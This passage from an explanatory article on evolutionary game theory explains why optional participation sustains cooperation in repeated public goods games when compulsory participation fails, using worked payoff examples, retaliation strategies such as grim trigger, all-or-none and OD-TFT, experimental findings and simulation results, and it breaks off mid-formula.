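# Why optional participation can sustain cooperation in repeated public goods games when compulsory participation does not

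## The public goods game, repetition and the option to stay out

A public goods game is a model that economists, biologists and philosophers use to study free-riding. Each member of a group decides whether to pay into a common pot. The pot grows by some factor, and the members share it equally, including those who paid nothing. Everyone does better when all pay than when nobody does, but each member does even better by keeping their own money while the others pay. In the usual version, everyone in the group has to take part. In an optional game, a player can also stay out and receive a modest income that does not depend on what others do.

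In many models, contributions collapse when everyone must take part but survive when people are free to stay out. This is surprising because a right to leave could let contributors escape and groups fall apart. Theorists have offered several explanations. Staying out gives contributors another way to respond to free-riders, and a walkout can end a group that free-riders were exploiting. A group that loses members may also become small enough for members to gain by contributing, and people who can move may find more cooperative groups. Each explanation requires its own conditions, so the result depends heavily on how the game is set up.

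Hauert and Szabó (2003), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, describe a typical laboratory version. An experimenter gives four players $10 each, doubles whatever they put into a common pool and splits the result equally among them. If all four invest everything, each ends up with $20. If one invests nothing and the others invest everything, the pool grows from $30 to $60 and each player receives $15. The player who invested nothing also keeps the original $10 and ends up with $25. Each invested dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who invested it. According to *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002), players often invest a good deal at first, but investment drops off within a few rounds when the game is repeated.

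### One round, with numbers

Suppose n players are invited and m take part. Of these, x are cooperators, who each pay c into the pot, and the rest are defectors, who pay nothing. The pot of xc grows by a factor of r, and the m participants share it equally. A defector therefore gets rxc/m, and a cooperator gets rxc/m − c.

Whatever the other participants do, one more contribution adds rc to the pot and returns rc/m to the contributor. The contributor's net change is rc/m − c, which is a loss whenever r is below m. The group as a whole gains rc − c, which is positive whenever r is above 1. So when r lies between 1 and m, every participant prefers to defect, although all of them would rather have full cooperation, worth (r − 1)c each, than full defection, worth 0. Hauert and Szabó point out that if r were larger than the number of participants, each invested dollar would return more than a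 dollar to its investor and the dilemma would ease, even though defectors would still earn more than the cooperators in their group.

*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (Chen, Zhou and Wang, 2022) uses an example with three players, c = 1 and r = 1.4. Each contribution of 1 then gives 0.47 to every player, including the contributor. If all three cooperate, each nets 0.40. If one defects, the defector gets 0.93 and the two cooperators end up slightly below zero. If all three defect, each gets 0.

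Chen and colleagues made this game optional by giving anyone who stays out a payoff, σ, of 0.1. Such a player is called an abstainer, or a "loner" in much of the literature. The payoffs to one player, given what the other two do, are as follows.

| The other two players | Contribute | Defect | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both contribute | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| One contributes, one defects | −0.07 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
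| Both defect | −0.53 | 0 | 0.10 |
| One contributes, one stays out | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| One defects, one stays out | −0.30 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Both stay out | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last row depends on a special rule. If only one player turns up, there is nobody to share with, so the round does not take place and that player also receives σ. Without this rule, a lone contributor would pay 1, get 1.4 back and earn as much as a member of a fully cooperative group, which would make the public good a profitable private investment.

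σ must also lie between 0 and (r − 1)c, here 0 and 0.40, for the option to be interesting. Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994), in *Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals*, set out the alternatives for two players. If staying out yields less than the worst result of playing, everyone should always play. If it yields more than the best result, nobody ever should. Between those extremes, the decision depends on what a player expects of the others. In the three-player case, suppose that both others will take part and that each will contribute with probability p. A player who intends to contribute does better by taking part only if p is above about 0.68, while one who intends to defect needs a p of only about 0.11. On these numbers, staying out appeals most to contributors, the people a group would like to keep.

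In a single round without the option to stay out, mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing course alone. With the option, a player who faces two defectors gets 0 by defecting and 0.10 by leaving, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. But "contribute" is never better than "defect" in any row of the table, so self-interested players who meet once will end up with 0.10 each, which is more than 0 but far less than 0.40. Similarly, mutual abstention replaces mutual defection in the optional prisoner's dilemma, a related two-person game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). For self-interested players, then, the option to stay out produces cooperation only when combined with repetition or with the way behaviour spreads through a population.

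In a compulsory public goods game, each player must take part and receive a share, but may still contribute nothing. Hauert and Szabó use the term for games in which cooperating and defecting are the only choices. A tax with effective collection is compulsory in a much stronger sense, since it would remove the free-riding problem by force. Theorists compare people who cannot avoid one another with people who can, when nobody in either case can make anyone contribute.

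### Ways of leaving, and what leavers lose

In the model of Chen and colleagues, players can opt out for a round, receive a payoff of σ and return whenever they like. The group therefore survives, and players can opt out in response to what happened in the previous round.

A player who leaves for good gives up every later share of the pot as well as the current one. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons (1984), in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, thought of exit in this way, as a move that puts a person beyond the reach of the side effects that members of the old group have on one another. If a group needs all its members to continue, one permanent departure ends it for everybody.

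A person may also leave one group to join another. The value of the move then depends on who is in the other group and whether they will accept a newcomer, so a fixed σ can't represent it. *Unlocking the Doors of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Boone and Macy, 1999) sets out two opposite expectations about how this freedom affects cooperation. Partners who can leave depend less on each other's future help, which weakens their reason to cooperate now. But they can also be selective about their partners, which might reward those who cooperate.

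Writers on the optional prisoner's dilemma do not always make clear which kind of exit they mean. The philosopher Philip Kitcher often meant an animal acting alone, such as a baboon that grooms itself instead of trading grooming with a partner. Others mean sitting out in the hope of finding a more suitable partner later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the difference may or may not matter in a single round, but it should matter in repeated and evolutionary play.

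Another condition, implicit in the formula, is that the pot goes only to the m participants, so an abstainer gets only σ. Such a good is excludable, which means that its benefits can be withheld from those who stay out, as with a members' tool library. Many things that people ordinarily call public goods are not excludable. The encyclopedia's own examples include national defence and clean air, which reach everyone in the country whether or not they helped provide them. Someone who "stayed out" of providing goods like these would still receive the benefit and collect σ as well, which would be free-riding with a higher payoff. Strictly speaking, the optional public goods game is about what economists usually call a club good.

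People who stay out of a public goods game can affect the good whether or not they enjoy it. Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* that most models leave out this effect. In their examples, a patient who goes to a private clinic relieves crowding in the public one, and an expert who quits a knowledge-sharing group takes some of the group's knowledge along. They therefore let each non-participant add an amount to the pot, or take an amount from it, before the participants share it out. When that amount is zero, the model is the same as the ordinary optional game.

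### Who meets again, and how behaviour changes

"Repeated" can also mean two different things. In one kind of study, the same people play together every round. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025), for instance, reports on 134 Honduran villages where villagers played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Members of such a group can base their choices on what the others did in the previous round, so anyone tempted to defect has to consider how the others will react.

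How much the reaction matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's. δ can also represent the probability that there will be a next round. John Nash made that point in the early 1950s, in comments on an experiment in which two people played the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Chen and colleagues mostly study the limiting case in which the rounds go on forever and later payoffs count as much as present ones. This is the most favourable setting for deterring defection by threatening future losses.

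Other models form new groups of strangers for each game. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues assume a large population from which a few players are drawn at random for a single game. Each player arrives with a fixed strategy (contribute, defect or stay out) and does not adjust it to the others in the group. Players have no memory and cannot tell who defected, so they cannot retaliate. If the option to stay out still helps contributors under these conditions, it cannot do so by strengthening a threat of retaliation.

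Models also differ in what they assume about the players' minds. *Games Social Animals Play* (Kitcher 1999), a commentary on Brian Skyrms's book about the evolution of the social contract, describes two ways to explain a social arrangement. One can show that it results from the rational decisions of those involved, or how it might have evolved. Theorists who analyze rational decisions assume that players look ahead, and search for equilibria. In an evolutionary analysis, strategies that earn more become more common, through genes or because people copy those who are doing well, and players don't need to understand the game.

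In the example, three defectors each earn 0. A player who looks ahead leaves at once, because staying out earns 0.10. In a population where players only copy others, nothing changes until someone stays out by accident or as an experiment and earns 0.10, which leads others to copy them.

The simulations of Chen and colleagues combine retaliation within groups with evolution across the wider population. Groups of three play the repeated game, and on a slower timescale the population's 100 members copy strategies that have earned more.

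The standard of success also depends on the method. Theorists of rational play usually look for an equilibrium in which everyone contributes. Hauert and colleagues report a weaker result, in which the number of contributors rises and falls but they never take over the population or die out. Both results are called sustained cooperation, so a reader who wants to know how much people contribute has to check which one a paper reports.

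### Where the contrast came from

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Both confess, and both do worse than if they had kept silent. Neither can opt out of the game. According to Hauert and colleagues, the political scientist John Orbell and the psychologist Robyn Dawes remarked that most analyses had tacitly assumed this constraint, whereas in most real cases people can choose whether to play.

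Orbell and Dawes (1993), in *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, modelled the freedom to decline to play and tested the model in a laboratory, where total earnings were higher when people could decline. Their 1994 paper with Schwartz-Shea lists several authors who had noted this freedom during the 1980s, including Gordon Tullock and Toshio Yamagishi.

Jeong, Oh and colleagues (2014), in *Optional games on cycles and complete graphs*, trace the evolutionary literature on optional games to a 1993 paper by Kitcher and a 1995 paper by John Batali and Kitcher, which compared "optional" and "compulsory" versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to Batali and Kitcher, populations playing the compulsory game could stay stuck at low cooperation for many generations, while those playing the optional games could escape. In their fully optional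 game, players could abstain and also signal which opponents they were willing to play. They called the game with abstention but no signals "semi-optional", which is closer to what most later authors mean by optional.

Kitcher later judged the 1993 analysis too simple because it left out the alliances that social primates depend on, but he kept its main idea. When animals can choose their partners and opt out of any interaction, what they do now affects what they will earn later. This explanation works only if someone remembers past behavior. In 2002, Hauert and colleagues extended the option to opt out to larger groups in a model without memory, and contributors still persisted.

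## Why repeated play often fails when everyone must take part

Repetition can sustain full contribution even when group members cannot leave. The simplest strategy that does this is grim trigger: contribute until anyone defects, then never contribute again. When everyone follows it, a member who defects once loses all the later benefits of cooperation. In theory, this threat works under fairly mild conditions, but several ordinary features of group life weaken it or trigger it by accident.

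### What repetition can do

In the three-player example with c = 1 and r = 1.4, each member of a fully contributing group nets 0.40 a round. A member who defects gets 0.93 in that round, which is 0.53 more, but then gets 0 in every later round because the other two have stopped contributing. With a discount factor of δ, losing 0.40 in each later round adds up to 0.40δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds the 0.53 gain when δ is above about 0.57.

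The same comparison works for any group. Contributing forever is worth (r − 1)c/(1 − δ), while defecting yields r(n − 1)c/n once and nothing afterwards. Contributing is at least as good when

δ ≥ (n − r)/(r(n − 1)).

This condition is easy to meet. If δ is the chance of another round, 0.57 means the game lasts only 2.3 rounds on average. Larger groups need a slightly higher δ, but with r at 1.4 the threshold is only 0.68 for ten players and stays below 0.72 for any group size. The threat is also credible, since a player who expects the others to defect from now on has no reason to keep contributing.

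*Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024) gives an example with four players. Each has a token worth $1 to its owner if kept, or $0.50 to every player if invested. When all four invest, each earns $2. A lone defector earns $2.50, then $1 a round once everyone has stopped investing. If there is a 5/6 chance of another round after each one, the defector gains 50 cents at first but can expect to lose $5 over the rest of the game. The formula requires a δ of only 1/3 here, well below 5/6.

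The general result is called the folk theorem because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it. Roughly, if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. In the compulsory public goods game, that amount is 0, the payoff from mutual defection. Full contribution gives each player more than 0, and so does an arrangement in which three players take turns skipping a contribution, which earns each of them 0.27 a round on average. Whether compulsory groups fail therefore depends on other conditions.

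But the folk theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium a group will reach, and permanent defection by everyone is an equilibrium too, as Anderson and colleagues point out. Once a group has settled into defection, it is hard to get out. In the three-player example, a member who starts contributing alone loses 0.53 a round. If two start together, they still lose 0.07 each while the third gains 0.93. Those who start contributing gain only if all three do so at the same time, and they have no way to arrange this within the game.

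A known last round also undermines the threat. Self-interested players defect in that round whatever happened before, because they have no future cooperation to lose. Knowing this, they also defect in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The economists Ambrus and Pathak note that standard theory therefore predicts no contributions in games of fixed length, and that much experimental evidence contradicts this prediction.

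### Why withholding is a blunt punishment

In a two-person game, a player who stops cooperating after a defection hurts only the defector. In a larger group, the same response hurts everyone else. Suppose Ana and Ben contribute in the three-player example and Dan does not. If Ana stops contributing in protest, Dan's payoff falls by 0.47, but so does Ben's, even though he contributed. Ben then has an even stronger reason to stop. In the basic game, players can punish only by withholding contributions, and cannot single Dan out as they could with a fine.

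In *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups* (1988), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed players who contribute in the first round and afterwards contribute only if enough of the others did so in the previous one. If the rule is lenient, a few defectors can free-ride indefinitely. A strict rule prevents this, but it sustains cooperation only in groups where nearly everyone follows it, and such groups are rare while the strategy is rare. If half of a population reciprocates and groups form at random, a reciprocator has two like-minded partners in a quarter of groups of three, but nine in only about one in 500 groups of ten. In all the other groups, strict reciprocators contribute in the first round and get no lasting cooperation in return.

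This doesn't contradict the grim-trigger formula, in which group size hardly matters. The formula assumes that everyone already follows the strategy and tests whether one person would gain by abandoning it, whereas Boyd and Richerson studied whether reciprocity could spread in the first place.

In a group, it is also hard to know whom to reciprocate, as Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014) point out in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*. Players can still use grim trigger when contributions are anonymous, because they need to know only that somebody defected, and they can tell that from the size of the pot. But they cannot aim a milder response at the person responsible.

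### Mistakes, and strategies that recover from them

People sometimes fail to contribute because they forget, misread instructions or run short of money. Under grim trigger, one such slip ends cooperation for good. If each player accidentally fails to contribute in 1% of rounds, the first slip comes after about 34 rounds on average in a group of three, and after about 10 rounds in a group of ten.

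Pinheiro and colleagues looked for strategies that still work when players make mistakes. They simulated a population of 100 playing in groups of two to ten, where players could use any rule based on how many people had contributed in the previous round. For groups of five there are 128 such rules, counting the choice of an opening move. The most successful rule was all-or-none, under which a player contributes only if everyone contributed or everyone defected in the previous round. If one member of a group using this rule defects by mistake, the whole group defects in the next round. Since everyone has then done the same thing, they all contribute again in the round after that.

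All-or-none has another advantage over simple reciprocity. Unconditional contributors can drift into a population of reciprocators because the two behave alike as long as nobody defects, and defectors can then exploit the unconditional contributors. All-or-none players keep unconditional contributors from spreading by exploiting them after a mistake. But all-or-none overtakes constant defectors only after it reaches a critical share of the population. The conditions in the main simulations also favored contributors, who got back 85% of each contribution, compared with 47% in the three-player example.

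The punishment lasts only one round, and that may be too short. Suppose that future payoffs count as much as present ones. A player who defects against all-or-none partners gets r(n − 1)c/n, then 0 in the round of mutual defection, after which cooperation resumes. Contributing throughout would have earned 2(r − 1)c over the same two rounds. Deterring the defection requires

2(r − 1)c ≥ r(n − 1)c/n, or r ≥ 2n/(n + 1).

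With three players, cooperation can last only if r, the factor that multiplies contributions, is at least 1.5. At r = 1.4, a player who defects while the other two contribute earns 0.93 over two rounds, compared with 0.80 for continuing to contribute. A player who exploits the others this way every other round averages 0.47 per round, while the other two average slightly less than zero.

According to Chen and colleagues, earlier simulations of compulsory games often reached high cooperation when all-or-none was an equilibrium and favoured defection when it wasn't. Their own compulsory groups, playing at r = 1.4, fit that pattern and cooperated little. Grim trigger punishes harshly enough to deter defection at r = 1.4, but cooperation can't resume after a mistake. All-or-none lets cooperation resume, but its punishment is too light to deter defection at that value of r.

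### Longer memories

Players who remember more than one round can punish for longer and still forgive. In *Memory-n strategies of direct reciprocity*, Hilbe, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2017) required a good strategy to keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, return to cooperation within k rounds of a mistake, and answer a defection by defecting for k rounds. They proved that any strategy meeting all three requirements is equivalent to a longer version of all-or-none, in which a player contributes only if everyone made the same choice in each of the last k rounds.

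A defector now earns 0 for k rounds instead of one. For the public goods game, the condition of Hilbe and colleagues becomes k ≥ (n − r)/(n(r − 1)). In the three-player example the right-hand side is 1.33, so two rounds of memory are enough. Over the three rounds, the defector still gets 0.93 in total, but contributing would have earned 1.20. Rearranging the condition gives the smallest r at which each version works.

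| Group size | One round remembered | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.49 | 1.33 |

Chen and colleagues found low cooperation in compulsory groups at r = 1.4 partly because they assumed that players react only to the last round. A forgiving strategy would be stable at this r if players remembered two rounds, or three rounds in a group of ten. Letting players sit out a round also lowers the r needed for stability.

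*Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014) studies group size and memory together by treating a game in which n players remember m rounds as a game in which n × m players remember one round. Even with two players, Hilbe and colleagues count 65,536 deterministic strategies that use two rounds of memory and more than 10 billion billion that use three, which may help explain why theorists so often consider only one round.

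In the two-player simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, when players remembered two rounds, cooperation rose sharply once its benefit passed 1.5 times its cost. When they remembered only one, substantial cooperation required a benefit of more than twice the cost. A longer memory helped little if players remembered only how often others had cooperated, and not in which rounds.

More memory is not always better, however. According to *Adaptive coordination promotes collective cooperation in repeated social dilemmas* (2024), all-or-none strategies are most common at one particular memory length and quickly become rarer when memory is shorter or longer. A long memory makes mistakes more damaging. Members who all use the same all-or-none strategy always intend the same action, so a round is unanimous unless someone makes a mistake. If each of ten members makes a mistake 1% of the time, about 90%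 of rounds are unanimous. The group then tries to contribute about 82% of the time if it waits for two unanimous rounds in a row, but only about 37% of the time if it waits for ten.

Murase and Baek (2021), in *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, constructed a different strategy for players who make mistakes. Its followers aim for full cooperation but make sure no other player ends up earning more than they do. They punish defection, accept punishment for their own mistakes and take any chance to restore cooperation. To do this, they must remember the previous 2n − 1 rounds, which is hard for people in a large group because the number rises from five rounds with three players to 19 with ten.

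A recent alternative replaces the detailed record with a running score. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies two players, with an extension to three. A player's score starts at zero, rises by one after a round in which both players did the same thing, and falls by one after a round in which they differed. The player cooperates only when the score is at its maximum, which is a set threshold. If the two players' actions differ at that point, the score drops to zero.

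When cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, this strategy is an equilibrium if the threshold is at least c/(b − c). If the benefit is 1.2 times the cost, for example, the threshold must be at least 5. All-or-none needs the same number of remembered rounds in the two-player game, so the running score doesn't make cooperation stable at lower benefits. Its advantage is easier recovery, because a slip during the rebuilding phase sets players back one point, whereas all-or-none players would have to restart their count. Zhang and colleagues also found that two all-or-none players with different memory lengths mostly failed to cooperate, while pairs with different score thresholds usually managed it. When they let 50 thresholds compete, a moderate one did best, because low thresholds deterred defection too little and high ones delayed cooperation for too long.

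### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and colleagues tested how the ending of a game affects the usual decline in contributions. They put 180 students into fixed groups of four, using the payoffs described above but with five tokens per person in each round. Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play eleven. In the remaining groups, the experimenters rolled a die after each round and ended the game if it came up six. Students in all three conditions began by investing about half their tokens. In the six-round games, investment dropped steeply in the last round, and in the eleven-round games it fell to about half a token per person near the end. In the games with a random ending, investment dipped in the fifth round and then returned to about 2.5 tokens per person.

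The chance of another round therefore helped, but it did not produce full contribution, even though it was far above what grim trigger requires. Other experiments give weaker support. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, compared games of five rounds with games that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Overall, they found no significant difference in contributions, although contributions in a four-person version close to Anderson's were higher when the ending was random. In a 2014 experiment with groups of five, Tan and Wei also found similar average contributions whether or not players knew which round was last, but contributions dropped steeply near the end only when players knew.

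Researchers disagree about why people contribute at first and why they stop. Some credit concern for others, while some think that many participants misunderstand the game. A common view is that both play a part. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), which describes this dispute, also cites a meta-analysis of experiments that asked people how much they would give for each possible level of giving by others. About 61% were conditional cooperators, whose contributions depended on what others gave, and 19% were free-riders, who gave nothing. At that rate, roughly two-thirds of randomly formed groups of five would contain at least one free-rider. Since the others can respond only by giving less, one free-rider could be enough to start a decline.

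Hausladen and colleagues analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated games. They classed 21.4% of the players as "switchers", who moved back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Earlier studies had often put this behaviour down to confusion or noise. Hausladen and colleagues recommend patience, because switchers who defect often return to cooperating soon afterwards. Grim trigger would work poorly with such players, since it would turn a brief lapse into permanent defection.

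### Lasting high and low contributions in Honduras

An average decline can hide large differences between people. The Honduran experiment in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* involved 2,591 villagers, who received 12 lempiras in each round and chose how much to put into a pot that the experimenters doubled. A day's cash income in the area was about 50 lempiras. The players couldn't identify or communicate with the others in their group, and they didn't know how many rounds they would play. By the formula above, grim trigger could have sustained full contribution if the players had thought the chance of another round was at least 3/8.

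The average contribution fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, a much smaller decline than in the students' eleven-round games. The number of players giving nothing rose from 165 in the first round to 224 in the last, while the number giving everything stayed between about 218 and 237. Over the ten rounds, players separated into a high path averaging about 9 lempiras and a low path averaging about 4. The researchers estimate that a player on the high path had a 97% chance of staying there from one round to the next, and a player on the low path had a 99% chance. Players therefore rarely switched paths, and more moved down than up. A village had about an even chance of finishing high if 60% of its players began above 5.75 lempiras, and its chances rose steeply above that share.

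So compulsory participation did not lead everyone to defect, and even players on the low path gave well above zero. It is less clear what kept people on their paths. The researchers interpret the pattern as feedback, in which early generosity encourages more generosity. But they estimated the paths for individual players and for villages, and each village contained several groups that played separately. Depending on the statistical method, they also estimate that people gave anywhere from almost nothing to nearly one lempira more for each extra lempira that the others in their group had given on average in the previous round. Across all players, those who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more the next time, and those who gave more than that tended to give less. This movement toward the middle is hard to reconcile with a tipping point at 5.75. Some of the lasting divide may exist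 because some people are consistently more generous than others.

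## Opting out for a round as part of retaliation

In the three-player example with r = 1.4, all-or-none fails because a defector loses less from one round of mutual defection than it gained by defecting. Chen and colleagues asked what happens if the same players can also sit out a round for a payoff of σ. Players base each choice on how many people contributed, defected or stayed out in the previous round, so they need to know only the size of the pot and how many people took part, not who did what.

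This setting rules out two other ways in which exit might help. Players can't move to a better group, so contributors can't seek one another out. And because r is below 2, contributors get back less than they put in even when only two people take part (0.70 for each 1 contributed). Any benefit from the option to stay out must therefore come from how players respond to earlier rounds.

### Two rounds of retaliation, then a return

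Chen and colleagues identified three related classes of strategies that can sustain cooperation under these conditions. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Dan all use the first, OD-TFT, and that Dan defects once. All three defect in the next round, stay out in the round after that, and then contribute again. If they all use the second, DO-OFT, they stay out in the next round, defect in the round after that, and then contribute again.

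The strategies are named for their responses, so the letters don't follow the order of events. OD-TFT players resume contributing after everyone has opted out (O) and opt out after everyone has defected (D). They answer a lone defection by defecting, as in tit-for-tat (TFT). DO-OFT players resume contributing after everyone has defected and defect after everyone has opted out. They answer a lone defection by opting out, or "opt-out for tat" (OFT). The third class, OD-TFTC, follows the same sequence as OD-TFT, except that if one player contributes while the others defect, everyone contributes in the next round.

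| What happened in the previous round | OD-TFT | DO-OFT | OD-TFTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three contributed | Contribute | Contribute | Contribute |
| Two contributed, one defected | Defect | Stay out | Defect |
| One contributed, two defected | Defect or stay out | Any action | Contribute |
| All three defected | Stay out | Contribute | Stay out |
| Two defected, one stayed out | Defect | Defect or stay out | Defect |
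| All three stayed out | Contribute | Defect | Contribute |

A round can also end in other ways, for example with two players contributing and one staying out. The definitions don't specify a response to most of these outcomes, so each class contains many strategies. A three-player round has ten possible outcomes and players have three possible responses to each, so there are 59,049 possible strategies, and only 459 belong to the three classes.

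### Whether a defection pays

When Dan defects against contributors, he earns r(n − 1)c/n in that round. Under any of the three strategies, he then gets 0 in one round and σ in another before full cooperation resumes. If he had contributed throughout, he would have earned (r − 1)c in each of the three rounds. When later payoffs count as much as present ones, he gains nothing by defecting if

r(n − 1)c/n + 0 + σ ≤ 3(r − 1)c,

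which rearranges to

σ ≤ (2n + 1)rc/n − 3c.

With three players, c = 1 and r = 1.4, σ can be at most about 0.27, well above the 0.10 in the example. The next table compares these strategies with other ways the group might respond.

| What the group does | Defector's payoff, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defects, all contribute | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| After a defection, all stay out once | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.43 |
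| After a defection, all defect once (all-or-none) | 0.93 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.33 |
| After a defection, all defect, then stay out (OD-TFT) | 0.93 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.03 |
| After a defection, all stay out, then defect (DO-OFT) | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.03 |
| After a defection, all defect twice | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |

Dan must also have no reason to dodge the punishment once it has begun. Under OD-TFT, he could stay out while Ana and Ben defect and collect 0.10 immediately, but they would then defect again and the punishment would start over. Over the next three rounds, Dan would earn 0.20, compared with 0.50 if he had accepted the punishment. Under OD-TFTC, he could contribute during the round of mutual defection and bring cooperation back one round early, but he would lose 0.53 and gain only 0.30.

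Chen and colleagues checked departures like these at every stage of the strategies. They relied on a standard result in game theory that if a player can never gain by departing from a strategy once and then returning to it, the player can't gain by departing more than once either.

The retaliation also hurts the players who did nothing wrong. Ana and Ben each lose 0.07 when Dan defects, then get 0 and 0.10 in the next two rounds. Each ends the three rounds with 0.03, which is 1.17 less than under full cooperation, while Dan ends with only 0.17 less.

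### Why a mild penalty helps

A round of staying out punishes Dan less than a round of mutual defection, because he gets 0.10 instead of nothing. Replacing the round of defection with a round of staying out would therefore make defecting more attractive. Staying out helps because the group can add it to a round of defection, and because it lets players with very short memories keep track of how much punishment they have carried out.

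Players in a compulsory game may want to punish for two rounds but remember only one. After a round in which everyone defected, they can't tell whether they have just finished the first round of punishment or the second. The punishment therefore ends after one round if their rule is to contribute after universal defection, and never ends if their rule is to defect again.

Opting out gives players a third action, which lets them tell the two stages of punishment apart. Under OD-TFT, a round in which everyone defected means the punishment is half finished, and one in which everyone stayed out means it is over. Players can therefore learn from the latest round what they would otherwise need a longer memory to know.

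Chen and colleagues tested this idea by giving players two ways of opting out. Both paid σ, so the second exit offered no extra income, but cooperation still rose markedly at r = 1.2 and r = 1.3. Players could now punish in three distinguishable steps, by defecting, leaving one way and then leaving the other. By the same arithmetic as before, this deters a defection when r is at least 1.26, whereas OD-TFT needs 1.33. That could account for the improvement at 1.3. At 1.2 even three steps are too few, so something else must explain the improvement there. Above r = 1.8, the second exit slightly reduced cooperation, possibly because longer punishments waste more rounds after a mistake.

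If staying out benefits players mainly by helping them keep count, they don't strictly need that option. Members of a compulsory group could also keep count if they had two visibly different ways of contributing nothing, such as keeping their money with or without raising a hand. Both rounds of punishment would then pay 0, and the strategy would deter defection at an r of 1.29, slightly lower than with the option to stay out.

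### The simulations

To test whether a population would reach the equilibrium, Chen and colleagues simulated populations of 100 players, using r = 1.4 and σ = 0.1. Everyone began with the same strategy, and then one player switched to another chosen at random. Depending on its payoff, the new strategy either spread to the whole population or died out before the next one appeared. 1% of the time, players took one of the other two actions instead of the one they intended. The researchers averaged the results of 1,000 runs, each of which introduced 100,000 new strategies.

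Players cooperated in 93.9% of cases when they could opt out and return, but cooperated little when the repeated game was compulsory. When players could opt out but couldn't respond to earlier rounds, the population spent about 61% of its time staying out and only about 20% contributing. Cooperation was therefore much higher when players could both opt out and react to others than when they could do only one of these.

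It made little difference whether a population began with everyone defecting, contributing or staying out, or with a random strategy. The researchers also repeatedly removed the option to opt out and then restored it. Cooperation collapsed soon after each removal and recovered each time the option was restored. This makes it unlikely that populations with the option cooperated only because they had found a good strategy by luck early on.

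Populations used strategies from the three classes more than 96% of the time, although these make up only 0.78% of possible strategies. Another version of the paper, *Voluntary participation boosts cooperation in repeated multiplayer games*, counts OD-TFTC as part of OD-TFT and reports a share of 90.2%. In a two-player version of the game, populations used OD-TFT or DO-OFT about 98% of the time.

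Optional participation helped most at intermediate values of r. When r was low, contributing returned too little even when players could opt out, and when r was above 1.8, compulsory groups also reached full cooperation. The researchers also tried different error rates, discount factors and selection strengths, as well as partly random strategies. Optional groups kept their advantage unless mistakes became too frequent.

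### Getting out of mutual defection

The equilibrium condition explains why a population might keep cooperating, but not how it starts. Compulsory groups can get stuck in mutual defection, but Chen and colleagues proved that no equilibrium strategy in their optional game keeps a group there, since staying out gives a higher payoff than mutual defection.

This makes things much easier for a newcomer, such as a single OD-TFT player in a group with two people who always defect. After all three defect, the newcomer stays out for a round while the other two defect, then returns and defects again. Leaving mistakes aside, the newcomer earns 0.10 every other round, an average of 0.05 per round, while the two defectors earn nothing. People who copy successful players will therefore tend to copy the newcomer.

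An all-or-none player in a compulsory group with the same two defectors does much worse. Whenever all three have defected, this player contributes in the hope that the others will too. They don't, so the player loses 0.53 every other round, or 0.27 on average, and each defector gains an average of 0.23. When players can opt out, a conditional contributor can become common in a population of defectors without first subsidising them.

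Chen and colleagues also removed strategies from the simulations to see which ones mattered. Without the three classes, cooperation fell from 93.9% to 71.5%. It fell to 40.2% when they also removed strategies that differed from these in one response, and to 26.2% when they removed those that differed in two. Cooperation stayed at about 94% when they removed only the similar strategies and kept the three classes, which suggests that the drop didn't occur just because players had fewer strategies to choose from.

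The 71.5% is surprisingly high. At these values of r and σ, no other strategy in the model both deters a lone defection and recovers from mistakes, so populations must have spent much of their time using cooperative strategies that others could exploit. Either those strategies lasted a long time before an exploiter appeared, or cooperation returned quickly after it broke down. The stability of the three classes explains only part of the difference between optional and compulsory groups. The easier escape from mutual defection probably explains some of the rest.

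### How much staying out should pay

A higher σ weakens retaliation, because the defector earns more during the round when everyone stays out. In the running example, a defector ends up 0.26 behind a steady contributor when σ is 0.01, and 0.17 behind when σ is 0.10. The difference disappears when σ is about 0.27.

But a very low σ gives people little reason to leave a group of defectors. The OD-TFT newcomer in the earlier example earns half of σ per round on average, which is 0.05 when σ is 0.10 and only 0.005 when σ is 0.01. In the simulations, one player copies another with probability

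1/(1 + e^(−s × payoff difference)),

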